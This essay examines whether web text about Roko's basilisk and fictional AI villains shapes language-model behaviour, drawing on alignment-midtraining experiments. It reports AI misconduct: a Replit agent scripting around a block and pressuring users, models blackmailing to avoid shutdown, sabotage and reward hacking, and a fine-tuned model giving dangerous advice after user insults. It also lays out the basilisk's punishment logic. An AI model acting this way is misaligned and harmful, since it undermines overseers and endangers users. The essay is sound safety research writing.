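odds after post-training = odds before × P(answers | bad) / P(answers | good),

where the odds compare the bad persona with the good one. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100, and text about misaligned AI raises them to 4 to 100. Suppose also that post-training contains twenty independent answers, each twice as likely from the good persona as from the bad one. Together they divide the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. The bad persona ends up at roughly 1 to 26 million with the extra text and 1 to 105 million without it. The text still makes the bad persona four times as likely, but nobody would notice.

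A commenter under *the void* replied that many different characters behave well during training, including some that would behave badly elsewhere. Suppose a third persona gives the same answers as the good one throughout training. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so post-training doesn't separate the two, and the fourfold increase from pretraining remains. By this reasoning, stories about AIs matter most where post-training provides no examples, and Hubinger's estimate applies best to behaviour that developers have thought to test and correct.

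Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, doubted that training follows such tidy rules of probability. He thought Hubinger's argument at most halved the worry, and suggested studying how well tendencies from early training survive later training. Jan Kulveit worried that strong pressure in post-training might itself entrench a bad pattern, such as a persona that lives under constant surveillance and becomes skilled at doublethink.

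AI Futures Project bases its argument on how current assistants behave. Claude doesn't act like the Terminator. It seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about these things and most fictional robots have other interests. The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies devote more of their computing power to it, but admits it has no formal argument that a larger share of computing power gives post-training more influence over a model's values.

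They do expect AIs to go wrong, but for other reasons. When developers reward a model for completing difficult tasks, it may learn to treat every other instruction as an obstacle. In their example, an AI agent from the software company Replit kept trying to edit a file it had been told to leave alone. After Replit blocked it, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, and then tried to persuade human users to make the change. An agent like this might harm somebody who stood in its way, but it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they failed to do years before.

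### Knowing a story and acting on it

A model can describe the basilisk without imitating it, just as people who know a great deal about murder rarely commit one. Advocates of the self-fulfilling view agree. When readers objected that a clever model would learn about deception even if developers removed every mention of it, Turner answered that they had misunderstood him. He was concerned that training on text which says "AI deceives" might strengthen the model's tendency to deceive, not that the model would find out about deception. He compared this to training a model on more mathematics than code, which makes it more mathematical but doesn't keep it from learning that code exists.

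It is hard to tell which text strengthens which tendency. Turner's essay includes an example from research that traces a model's answers back to its training data. The model wrote that it would prefer to keep functioning, and the text that most influenced this answer was a script about HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen pointed out in a comment on the essay that the second most influential text was a scene in which a man dying of thirst faces a snake. A model could therefore learn about self-preservation without any fiction about AI. It could learn about revenge in the same way, since people have long written about revenge.

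Lermen extends the argument to future systems, saying that an AI more capable than people wouldn't need human stories to discover that power is useful or that a threat can work. He still thinks it is somewhat worse to pretrain a model on the behaviour of evil AI characters. He would weakly favour removing from the training data Skynet, the hostile computer network in the Terminator films, and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a Harlan Ellison story in which an AI tortures the last humans. But he would keep LessWrong posts that explain why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. The basilisk is hard to classify this way because it is both an argument from LessWrong and a portrait of an AI that tortures people.

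Some people go further and think that text about misbehaving AIs does good. Another commenter under *the void* argued that a model will encounter opportunities to misbehave during later training anyway, so it is safer if it has already reasoned about them and rejected them. This person guessed that Anthropic's Opus models behave well partly because they know more about bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that such text helps. A model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs behaved better after post-training than one trained without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues suggest that a model which learns an undesirable behaviour early may be easier to train out of it.

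In a comment on Turner's essay, the LessWrong member Raemon gave a practical reason to keep such text. He hopes that slightly superhuman AIs will help make much more powerful ones safe, and they could hardly do this without knowing how an AI can go wrong. A model that knows the basilisk story can recognise when a user is trying to get it to play the basilisk, and can explain to a frightened person why the argument fails.

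### Where the two views part

Most of this debate is about text on AI in general, and the writers who call the basilisk a hyperstition usually mean its effect on people. When discussing training data, Turner uses the example of predictions that AIs will have bad goals, Marks and colleagues use film villains and paperclips, and Lermen uses Skynet and Ellison's story. Applying their arguments to the basilisk is therefore an inference. Nobody appears to have tested it by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes pages about the basilisk, then comparing how they treat people.

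Without such a test, the disagreement depends on three questions that other evidence can partly answer. One is whether the basilisk pages describe anything that fiction doesn't. If many novels and films already show AIs punishing people for failing to help them, a model would learn the pattern even if Roko had never written his post.

Another question is whether descriptions of AI change a model's behavior when they make up a realistic share of its training data. Researchers can fill a small model's training data with stories about evil machines, but in a commercial model's data such stories are mixed with trillions of other words, and the model then goes through extensive post-training.

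It also matters whether any model has already acted this way. Chatbots have threatened people, and some of those threats may have been retaliation for something the person had done. The distinctive sign of the basilisk's influence would be a threat against someone for failing to help an AI, when nobody had asked the model to play that role.

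## How web text describes the basilisk, and how it differs from fictional villains

Language models learn from web pages that describe the basilisk in different ways. In Roko's post, a good AI threatens people so that they will act differently before it exists. In many retellings, the AI punishes people out of anger or for no stated reason. If the story influences models at all, it does so mostly through retellings, few of which keep Roko's reasons.

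### Seven versions of the story

The versions below run from Roko's post to a September 2026 column. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the key passages from Roko and Slate, and TheWrap's *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check* quotes the programmer Gilfoyle's line from the HBO comedy.

| Version | Why the AI punishes | Whom, and for what | Good or evil | Writer's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
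| Roko's post, 2010 | To make people give more, so that things are likelier to go well | Potential donors who knew about existential risks and kept some spare money | Good | Takes the danger seriously and argues against building the AI |
| RationalWiki | To arrive sooner and save lives | People who knew the task mattered and did too little | Good, by a utilitarian's reckoning | Explains and ridicules |
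| Slate, 2014 | To bring itself into existence, since blackmail works on the victim | People who accept the theory and would give in | Evil | Rejects the argument, but thinks it dangerous to believers |
| Business Insider, 2014 | Because people held it back from improving the world | Anyone who didn't help | Good aims | Jokes |
| *Silicon Valley*, 2018 | No reason | Anyone who didn't help | Unclear | Jokes, through a character who acts on it |
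| IFLScience, 2025 | To encourage donations, and also out of vengeance | People who knew and didn't help | Benevolent but "vengeful" | Explains, then calls it a little silly |
| Defector, 2026 | No reason | People who foresaw it and opposed it or refused to take part | Unclear | Rejects |

Roko's AI would punish only people who knew about the dangers facing humanity and held money back. RationalWiki's editors first widen the group to everyone who didn't help bring the AI about, but later explain that the threat technically covers only people who knew how important the task was. Gilfoyle drops the condition about knowledge. His "digital overlords" punish "those of us who did not help them get there", whether or not they had heard of the basilisk. Hearing the story no longer puts anyone at greater risk, which removes the reason for calling it a basilisk.

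In Albert Burneko's column for Defector, the AI would also punish people who worked to prevent it. Roko would be one of them, since he had argued that nobody should build it. Burneko imagines people worrying about what the AI might do to "themselves or their descendants". Including descendants avoids a problem that Roko's readers argued about at length, because an AI built after someone has died could punish their grandchildren without simulating anybody.

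Articles made the AI evil and vengeful in separate steps, both in the summer of 2014. In Slate, David Auerbach called it an "evil machine overlord", but his AI still had a forward-looking reason for blackmail. It blackmails people "as a rational actor" to get them to help. Business Insider kept the AI's good aims but turned the punishment into revenge, with robots that kill people "for preventing them from making the world a better place". Roko's donors had only given less than they could, and describing this as obstruction makes the punishment sound deserved.

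TheWrap's explanation of Gilfoyle's joke describes a malevolent AI that wants to eliminate every risk to its existence, including the people who created it, which is close to the plot of *The Terminator*. Gilfoyle wants to be a "helpful idiot" and asks his boss for an email confirming that he chipped in, but an AI that kills its creators would have no reason to spare him for helping.

The benevolent AI still appears in some later versions. In 2020 the writer at Freethought Blogs described a kind AI that coerces people into "doing the right thing", and James Felton's 2025 article for IFLScience quotes Roko's central paragraph. These seven versions show that the story varies a great deal, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of pages describe a kind AI or a cruel one. The shortest versions, such as Gilfoyle's single sentence and Burneko's opening summary, seem most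 likely to leave out the AI's benevolent motive, since the writer has no room or no use for it.

### Deterrence and retribution

People punish for two different reasons, deterrence and retribution. Deterrence uses the prospect of punishment to change what people do. A shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves to deter theft is protecting his goods, just as he is when he locks the door at night. Retribution gives people what they deserve for what they have already done. Someone who punishes for this reason thinks a wrongdoer ought to suffer even if nobody else will ever hear of it. Revenge is related to retribution but more personal, because the injured party does the punishing and may not care whether it is fair.

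The AI in Roko's post would punish people as a deterrent, not as retribution. He wrote that the threat would act as an incentive, and he called the punishment unjust, which he could not consistently have done if he thought its victims deserved it.

The two motives lead to different behavior. In the earlier numerical example, the AI loses 1 point by punishing a person, and someone who never yields to threats has a 10% chance of helping anyway. An AI that only wants to deter leaves her alone, because punishing her whenever she didn't help would lose it 0.9 points on average without making her more likely to help. If the AI also gets 5 points of satisfaction from each guilty person it punishes, its average net gain from punishing her is 0.9 × (5 − 1), or 3.6, so it punishes her if she doesn't help. With a person who does fear the threat, the AI still gets 20 by bluffing, but it now gets 19.3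 + 0.7 × 5, or 22.8, by carrying out the punishment.

Two of the best objections to Roko's argument therefore fail against a vengeful AI. Such an AI would have a reason to follow through once it existed, and refusing to give in would protect nobody. This popular version of the argument is simpler than Roko's and doesn't need timeless decision theory. But it assumes that somebody would build an AI that values punishment for its own sake, which Roko never assumed and his premises don't support.

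Some readers noticed the change. In *Roko's Basilisk, or why we're all going to robot hell*, a Penny Arcade forum thread discussing an article about the basilisk, one poster offers the correction that the argument has "nothing to do with being angry or any other emotion". The argument depends on the threat, which the AI has to carry out only because an empty threat wouldn't work.

The thread also has a reply to Charles Stross, who had objected that people alive today contribute only remotely to producing a superintelligence. According to the reply, if they bring forward the first machine in the series by ten years, they also bring forward every later generation by ten years. This holds only if each generation follows the last after a fixed interval. If something else sets the pace, such as the supply of computer chips, starting early may save much less time. But the reply is in the spirit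 of Roko's post, because it treats the punishment as a way to save time.

Felton's article contains both motives within a few paragraphs. He quotes Roko on the incentive to donate, then a thesis by the philosopher Isabel Millar. She calls the AI benevolent but gives it a "vengeful Abrahamic nature" and imagines it torturing a person "for the sin of putting him at existential risk". Her AI punishes people for endangering it, whereas Roko's cared about risks to humanity.

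The difference between the deterrent and vengeful versions could matter for a language model, which learns what tends to come before a punishment in a text. Explanations of the deterrent version usually pair the punishment with a discussion of donors, incentives and predictions, and few conversations with an assistant resemble that. In the vengeful version, somebody fails to help an AI and the AI hurts them. Many ordinary conversations could match that pattern, including any in which a user lets the assistant down. So if models do learn to retaliate from basilisk pages, they probably learn it more from careless retellings that make the AI vengeful than from Roko's post, though nobody has tested this.

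### How a warning became an appeal for help

Roko's conclusion was easy to lose because his claim was conditional. He described what such an AI might do if people built it, and a writer who repeats only that description leaves readers to work out his conclusion themselves.

Roko discussed what might happen "if a positive singularity does occur", but later writers often treated the superintelligence as inevitable. RationalWiki's editors call it "hypothetical, but inevitable", and Gilfoyle's explanation begins, "If the rise of an all-powerful artificial intelligence is inevitable". If readers accept this, refusing to build the AI is no longer an option, and Roko's own conclusion is left out of the story.

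According to LessWrong's wiki, RationalWiki's editors struggled to follow Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI. By 2015 their introduction described the basilisk as an argument that unnamed people used to win converts and even donations. When LessWrong lifted its ban that year, one member pointed out that nobody had given an example of anyone using it this way. By then other sites had made the same claim. Outer Places, a science fiction site, said that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an omnipotent AI, and Business Insider drew a similar lesson.

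The member suspected that these sites had taken the claim from RationalWiki, directly or indirectly. When writers rely on one another, each new article can look like further evidence to the next writer, even if all of them go back to a single misreading. The member's explanation is a reconstruction, and some journalists may have misread Roko on their own. His post was dense, part of the argument was in the comments, and people who hear about an all-powerful being that punishes people will be tempted to fill in the rest of the story the way religions usually tell it.

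The mistake also made the accusation against LessWrong more serious, because using a bad argument to frighten people out of their money would be extortion, while running a forum where somebody once posted one is a small fault. RationalWiki's editors later softened the wording. In a 2021 copy, they no longer refer to people using the argument, and write only that the basilisk suggests people should weigh punishment against reward and support such ideas or pay for them.

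Writers hostile to the basilisk spread its appeal for help as effectively as anyone. Burneko rejects the basilisk as an invitation to give up on human decisions, but he first has to explain its argument that the wise course is to help build the AI. A language model trained on his column is exposed to both the appeal and his contempt for it.

### AM, Skynet and HAL 9000

RationalWiki's editors contrast Roko's benevolent AI with a list of malicious ones from stories, films and games. Three are famous enough for a useful comparison.

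AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tormented for 109 years. Skynet, in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, is a military computer network that starts a nuclear war against humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills all but one of the crew.

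| AI | Why it harms people | Whom it harms | What they did | Moral excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's AI | To make people help before it exists | Donors who knew about the danger | Gave too little | It saves many more lives |
| AM | It hates the species that made it | The last five humans | Nothing in particular, at first | None |
| Skynet | It sees people as a threat to its survival | Humanity | Might destroy it | None |
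| HAL 9000 | To protect the mission, its secret and itself | The crew | Became suspicious and planned to disconnect it | The mission matters more |

Ellison had imagined endless torture by a machine 43 years before Roko, and in far more detail. His story even includes a punishment for one person's actions. When the narrator helps the others to die and so escape, AM turns him into a soft, shapeless creature that can't scream or kill itself.

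AM, the computer in Ellison's story, hates people for creating it with an immense mind and almost nothing to use it for. Roko's AI has almost the opposite grievance, since it punishes people for not creating it soon enough. The basilisk in Roth's short story is more like AM than like Roko's AI, because it takes revenge on its makers for a life of boredom and pain.

Skynet also resembles the basilisk in trying to influence the past. It sends a killer back in time to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the future leader of the human resistance. Roko's AI needs no time machine, since its victims are supposed to work out the threat for themselves. Skynet's motive is to remove an obstacle, rather than to deter anyone or to punish Connor, who hasn't done anything yet. TheWrap attributed the same motive to the basilisk.

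HAL is the only one of the three villains with much of an excuse. It tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. HAL's victims are a few colleagues who stand in its way, while Roko's AI would harm far more people for the sake of everyone else. But in both stories, a machine harms people it is supposed to serve and appeals to a greater good. Roko's moral justification was therefore less new than a comparison with only AM and Skynet suggests.

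Unlike AM, Skynet and HAL, the basilisk judges each person for what they failed to do. Religious writers used this idea long before Roko. In the Gospel of Matthew, Christ condemns people for not feeding the hungry or visiting the sick. Language models are trained on a great deal of scripture and commentary, so their training data would include people punished for omissions even without LessWrong. Roko made the judge an AI, and of the roles a language model might learn to play, that is the closest to an assistant's.

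The basilisk story is also about its reader, whereas AM in Ellison's story torments five fictional people. RationalWiki's editors write of an AI "punishing you or your future simulation", and Business Insider also warns "you" in its moral. Chatbots address users as "you" too, so these sentences are closer to what a chatbot could write than Ellison's narration is. This may make a model more likely to reuse them, but that is a guess.

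Finally, most writers present the basilisk as a claim about the real future, even when they think the claim is absurd. Many other warnings about AI are presented the same way, including the one about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. Roko seems to have originated the combination of a supposed forecast and a well-meaning AI that punishes the reader for failing to help.

### How often fictional AIs choose badly

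AI villains are easy to remember, which makes it hard to judge how typical they are. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried to measure this in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it listed 824, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. For each, it described the important moments, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

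People then labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions, choosing what they would want the machine to do. The fictional machines had done something acceptable only 21.2% of the time. Not all of them were villains, though. People approved, for example, when WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot in the Pixar film, looked after a green sprout it had found on a ruined Earth.

The figure sounds worse than it is. It comes from the small set that people labelled rather than from all 824 works, and the model searched for moments involving a moral choice. Science fiction depends on conflict, and a robot doing routine work correctly gives the researchers nothing to ask about. The score also combines every kind of bad decision, including HAL's refusal to let an astronaut back into the ship and a machine's decision to keep turning people into paperclips. Sermanet and colleagues didn't count how many of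 the machines were punishing somebody, or how many did so because a person had failed to help.

The same questions roughly test whether a model acts like the characters in its training data. The model chose acceptable answers 79.4% of the time without special instructions, and 95.8% of the time when given a written list of rules derived from the stories. It had supplied the plots from memory, but it usually chose differently from the characters. Under prompts designed to make it misbehave, its score fell to 23.3%, almost as low as the fictional machines' score. Adding the rules raised it to 92.3%. A post-trained model can evidently still make the bad choices, though this test doesn't show whether it learned them from science fiction.

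Some of the rules also reflected the conflict. *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", led the model to produce the rule that it should not start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". While assembling one list of 128 rules, the researchers' program discarded 579 candidates because a model flagged them as ethically problematic.

The model's most interesting mistake was changing Skynet's motive. In the film, Skynet attacks because it considers humans a threat to itself, but the model wrote a scene in which Skynet says, "I am driven by logic, by the imperative to preserve life on this planet." Sermanet and colleagues point out the error and say that most of the questions stay close to the original plots.

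Here a language model gave a villain a benevolent motive, the reverse of what people did to Roko's AI. The model may have added the motive to produce a proper dilemma, as its instructions encouraged. But it produced this excuse easily, and nothing suggests that it needed Roko's post to do so, since stories about machines that harm people for humanity's own good are common. This single error is weak evidence that models have already learned the basilisk's benevolent motive, its least villainous part, from other sources.

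### How much basilisk text there is

Researchers can count how often a phrase appears in a collection of training text, or corpus, if the developer has made the corpus public. The tool described in *Infini-gram* (2024) covers 5 trillion tokens. It sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there, as in a dictionary, so all the places where "Roko's basilisk" begins are next to one another in the list. The program counts them by finding the first and the last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which would take about 43 steps for a list of 5 trillion. On one large corpus, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

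The index takes up 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the whole collection. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index 7% of the size of a standard one of this kind, which makes it practical to search far larger collections. Anyone can enter a phrase on its web page.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often "Roko's basilisk" or the names of the three villains appear. A researcher could produce one in an afternoon, though interpreting it would take longer.

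Spelling is the first difficulty, because Infini-gram searches for exact tokens, which can change with a capital letter or a space before a word. To count how often the names of medical diagnoses occur, *Counting Clues* (2025) had to combine several forms of each name: as written, in lower case and capitalised, with and without a space in front. The basilisk's name has twelve forms, given a capital or lower-case B, three ways of writing or omitting the apostrophe, and the optional space. The tool accepts four alternatives at a time, so covering them all would take three searches, which would still miss Grimes's "Rococo Basilisk".

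The fictional villains' names are even more ambiguous as search terms. "AM" is also a verb, a time of day and a kind of radio broadcast. Hal is a man's name, and Skynet is a series of British military satellites. A researcher could require a second word nearby, such as "Ellison" for AM, but the tool only finds pairs within 1,000 tokens of each other, and many pages about Ellison's story would not mention him that close to "AM".

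An exact count also misses every retelling that doesn't use the name. Someone who jokes about thanking a chatbot so that it will spare them later may be thinking of the basilisk, *The Terminator*, or no particular story. But counting the phrase also overstates the number of separate accounts. RationalWiki's article repeats it many times, people have copied that article for offline reading, and the 2014 MetaFilter post consisted largely of its text. Developers usually delete duplicate pages before training, but a passage quoted in an otherwise different page tends to remain.

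Roko's paragraph about the "ominous possibility" appears word for word on LessWrong's wiki, in RationalWiki's article and in Felton's. A researcher could separately count the uses of a distinctive phrase from that paragraph and of Gilfoyle's line, to compare how often people reproduce the version in which the punishment is a deterrent and the version with no motive.

If a corpus of 5 trillion tokens contained 10,000 pages about the basilisk, each 1,000 tokens long, those pages would make up 10 million tokens, or two in every million. The corpus size, page count and page length are assumptions, not estimates from data.

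There is far more text about AI in general. Tice and colleagues, who trained models with and without such text, used a list of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds, such as HAL. The list removed 9.30% of their pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens. It was so broad that it would also catch many harmless documents. At two tokens per million, basilisk pages would account for about one million tokens in a corpus of that size, or one for every 46,500 tokens the list removed. If there were ten times as many basilisk pages as assumed, the ratio would be one to 4,650.

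Even with an accurate total, we would know little about what models learn from those pages. None of the seven versions in the table is a serious appeal to readers to help the AI, and the closest is a joke by a television character. Most of the writers reject or mock the argument, but to rebut it they usually have to describe the punishing AI first. Felton spends most of his article explaining the story. He remarks in passing that the argument sounds a little silly, but gives his reasons for dismissing it only near the end. Other pages hardly discuss an AI at all. According to LessWrong's wiki, later discussion has mostly been about how the moderators reacted, and a model learns more from those pages about Yudkowsky's angry reaction than about superintelligence.

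Reading a sample of pages would settle this better than counting. A researcher could draw 200 basilisk pages at random from a public corpus and record the same details for each as the table above gives for seven. This would estimate the share of pages that depict a vengeful AI to within about seven percentage points.

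## Do models take after the AIs they read about?

The amount of basilisk text matters only if text about AIs changes how a model acts. Tice and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch on data that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. Training each model took about 20,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and cost roughly $35,000, which is one reason such experiments are rare.

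### Models trained on different text about AI

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Each was trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had filtered nearly everything about AI. They trained a third on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, and a fourth on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. Other language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plot summaries. The documents made up about 1% of the training data, or 5 billion tokens in the first stage.

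To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers the AI something useful, such as more power or protection from shutdown.

The researchers produced closely matching documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. These scenarios test whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of bad choices. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the researchers told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

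| Training data | Matched scenarios, before post-training | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad-AI documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
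| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

In this setting, at least, a model does take after the AIs in its training text. The good-AI documents cut bad choices from 45% to 9% on the matched scenarios and from 40% to 6% on the others, and most of the advantage remained after post-training.

The bad-AI documents had a much smaller effect when the researchers spread them throughout training. Bad choices rose by six percentage points on the matched scenarios and not at all on the others. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, so even a rate of 51% doesn't show a real preference for misbehaving.

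This model behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. One reason may be that the documents explained why the AI hadn't chosen the good option, so a model trained on them learned something about that option too.

The bad-AI documents had a much stronger effect when the researchers added them only late in training. The researchers used 500 million tokens, a tenth as much text, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The rate of bad choices then rose to between 60% and 74%, including on scenarios with no matching documents, and these models were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. Pages about the basilisk are scattered through ordinary web data, so the weaker result probably better reflects their effect. A developer who happened to include many of them in the last stage would have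 more reason to worry.

The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from threatening a real person. One of their personality tests is closer to the basilisk's subject. In it, they tell the model that it is an AI and ask, for example, whether destroying someone's business as payback would be all right. Two of the four possible answers recommend hacking or spreading rumours. Before post-training, the model trained with good-AI documents scored lower for psychopathy and Machiavellianism on this test than the ordinary model or the one trained with bad-AI documents. Post-training removed most of these differences.

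### What the filter took out

The comparison between ordinary and filtered data is relevant to the basilisk because it involves text about AI that people really wrote. Without that text, bad choices fell from 45% to 31%. But along with stories of robot uprisings, the filter removed technical manuals and other documents that mentioned large language models or OpenAI. The researchers then repeated other documents to replace the missing text. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

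The ordinary model was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position in the list. The researchers presented every scenario in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the ordinary model's 45% may reflect this habit rather than anything it had learned about AI.

The examples of blocklist terms that Tice and colleagues print include HAL 9000 and Skynet but not the basilisk. The filter would still have caught most basilisk pages, because it removed any document that mentioned MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute) or that contained both a word such as "AI" or "robot" and one such as "evil", "kills" or "dangerous". It is hard to explain the basilisk without triggering one of these rules. The filtered model therefore probably learned from almost no basilisk text, but it also missed more than 46 billion tokens of other text, so nobody can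 tell from its score whether the basilisk pages mattered.

### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar experiment on a model comparable to o4-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' bad-AI documents, another on the same amount of their good-AI documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three further on mathematics, code and reasoning, but left out safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

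On the two-choice scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in seven chat-based tests. Both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the third on every test, whichever kind they had received. In tests where the model worked as an agent, such as attempting impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three copies were about equal on average.

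One of the chat tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, which is closer to the basilisk's conduct than anything in the two-choice scenarios. The copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved best, but the copy trained on documents about bad AIs also behaved substantially better than the copy trained on neither. If the model simply imitated the AIs it read about, the documents about bad AIs would have made it behave worse. OpenAI hypothesises that both kinds of document may have made the problem of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily.

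Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training overrides such documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional world where AI dispatchers choose crews for trading voyages by following a charter of rules, even when another crew would be cheaper. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

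They repeated this but replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. In a related experiment using reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

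If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, ordinary post-training should easily outweigh what a model has read about the basilisk in the situations it covers, since commercial assistants learn from far more examples of treating people decently. But Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples. For these rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The documents therefore had a noticeable, though unreliable, effect where later training gave the model no examples.

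Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about the principles each was supposed to follow, then fine-tuned them all on the same smaller set of examples. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. So what a model learns from descriptions of AI may settle questions that its later examples leave open, such as how to treat people who withhold their help, if the developer never thought to train it on that.

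Documents can also change what a model learns from its own behaviour. Models sometimes get high scores by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and a model that learns to do this on coding tasks may begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. If a model has learned from text that only villains cheat, it may treat its own cheating as evidence that it is playing a villain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that they could prevent this wider misbehaviour with documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad conduct.

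A later attempt failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then gave it coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The wider misbehaviour still appeared. These two results make it hard to predict how a set of documents will affect a model, even when researchers have written all of them to make the same point.

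### Science fiction as cause and cure

Anthropic has said that its models learned to blackmail from internet text about evil AIs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for a version of this claim. The safety examples in Claude 4's training were mostly ordinary chats and didn't show the model acting on its own with tools such as email. In tests where the model had such tools and learned that somebody planned to shut it down, it sometimes resorted to blackmail.

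Kutasov and colleagues think the model had too little relevant safety training and so treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story, acting as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits their explanation, since a model playing another AI would rely less on what it had learned about being Claude.

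They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in these tests. A larger collection of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

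This is strong evidence that text about AIs can affect whether a capable model threatens people, but weaker evidence that science fiction taught the model to do so. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction the most likely source, though they didn't retrain the model without it. Lermen thinks the model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, and stories about kind AIs might help even if it did.

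The same research gives some indication of which retellings of the basilisk could matter. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3%. If models learn bad conduct the same way, they might learn more from Roko's version, in which the AI explains why it punishes, than from short, vengeful retellings that give no reason, although the short ones are more like ordinary conversations. The researchers tested only good conduct, so either kind of retelling could matter more.

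Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. They rewrote public-domain books to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. They used about 880 million tokens of these books, more than 60 times as much text as Kutasov and colleagues' 14 million. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being known only by a special symbol. Both sets improved the two-choice results far less than documents about AIs in matching scenarios did.

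Fiction may teach a model less per page because so much of the text is about scenery, plot and other characters. But the more successful documents were also much more like the test, and some of them were science fiction, so the experiment compares general stories with targeted documents rather than fiction with fact. The models were also much smaller than Claude, and may have been less able to apply a lesson from a riverboat adventure to a question about deceiving their developers.

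But when the researchers told the model that it was the virtuous being in its training stories, it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary data. A description may influence a model more when the model takes it to be about the character it is playing, which would also explain why Claude's name made a difference in the sabotage test. No assistant shares the basilisk's name, but people usually describe it simply as "an AI".

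### Learning to retaliate from a hundred stories

The experiment that comes closest to teaching a model to punish people used stories about humans rather than AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In 100 of them, the person asking for help starts insulting the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice.

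The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on these stories and then had another AI play its user in ordinary conversations. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it partway through, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained on stories without insults gave harmful advice in only 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In one example, a user asks about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The assistant answers sensibly until the user insults it, then recommends bypassing the breaker.

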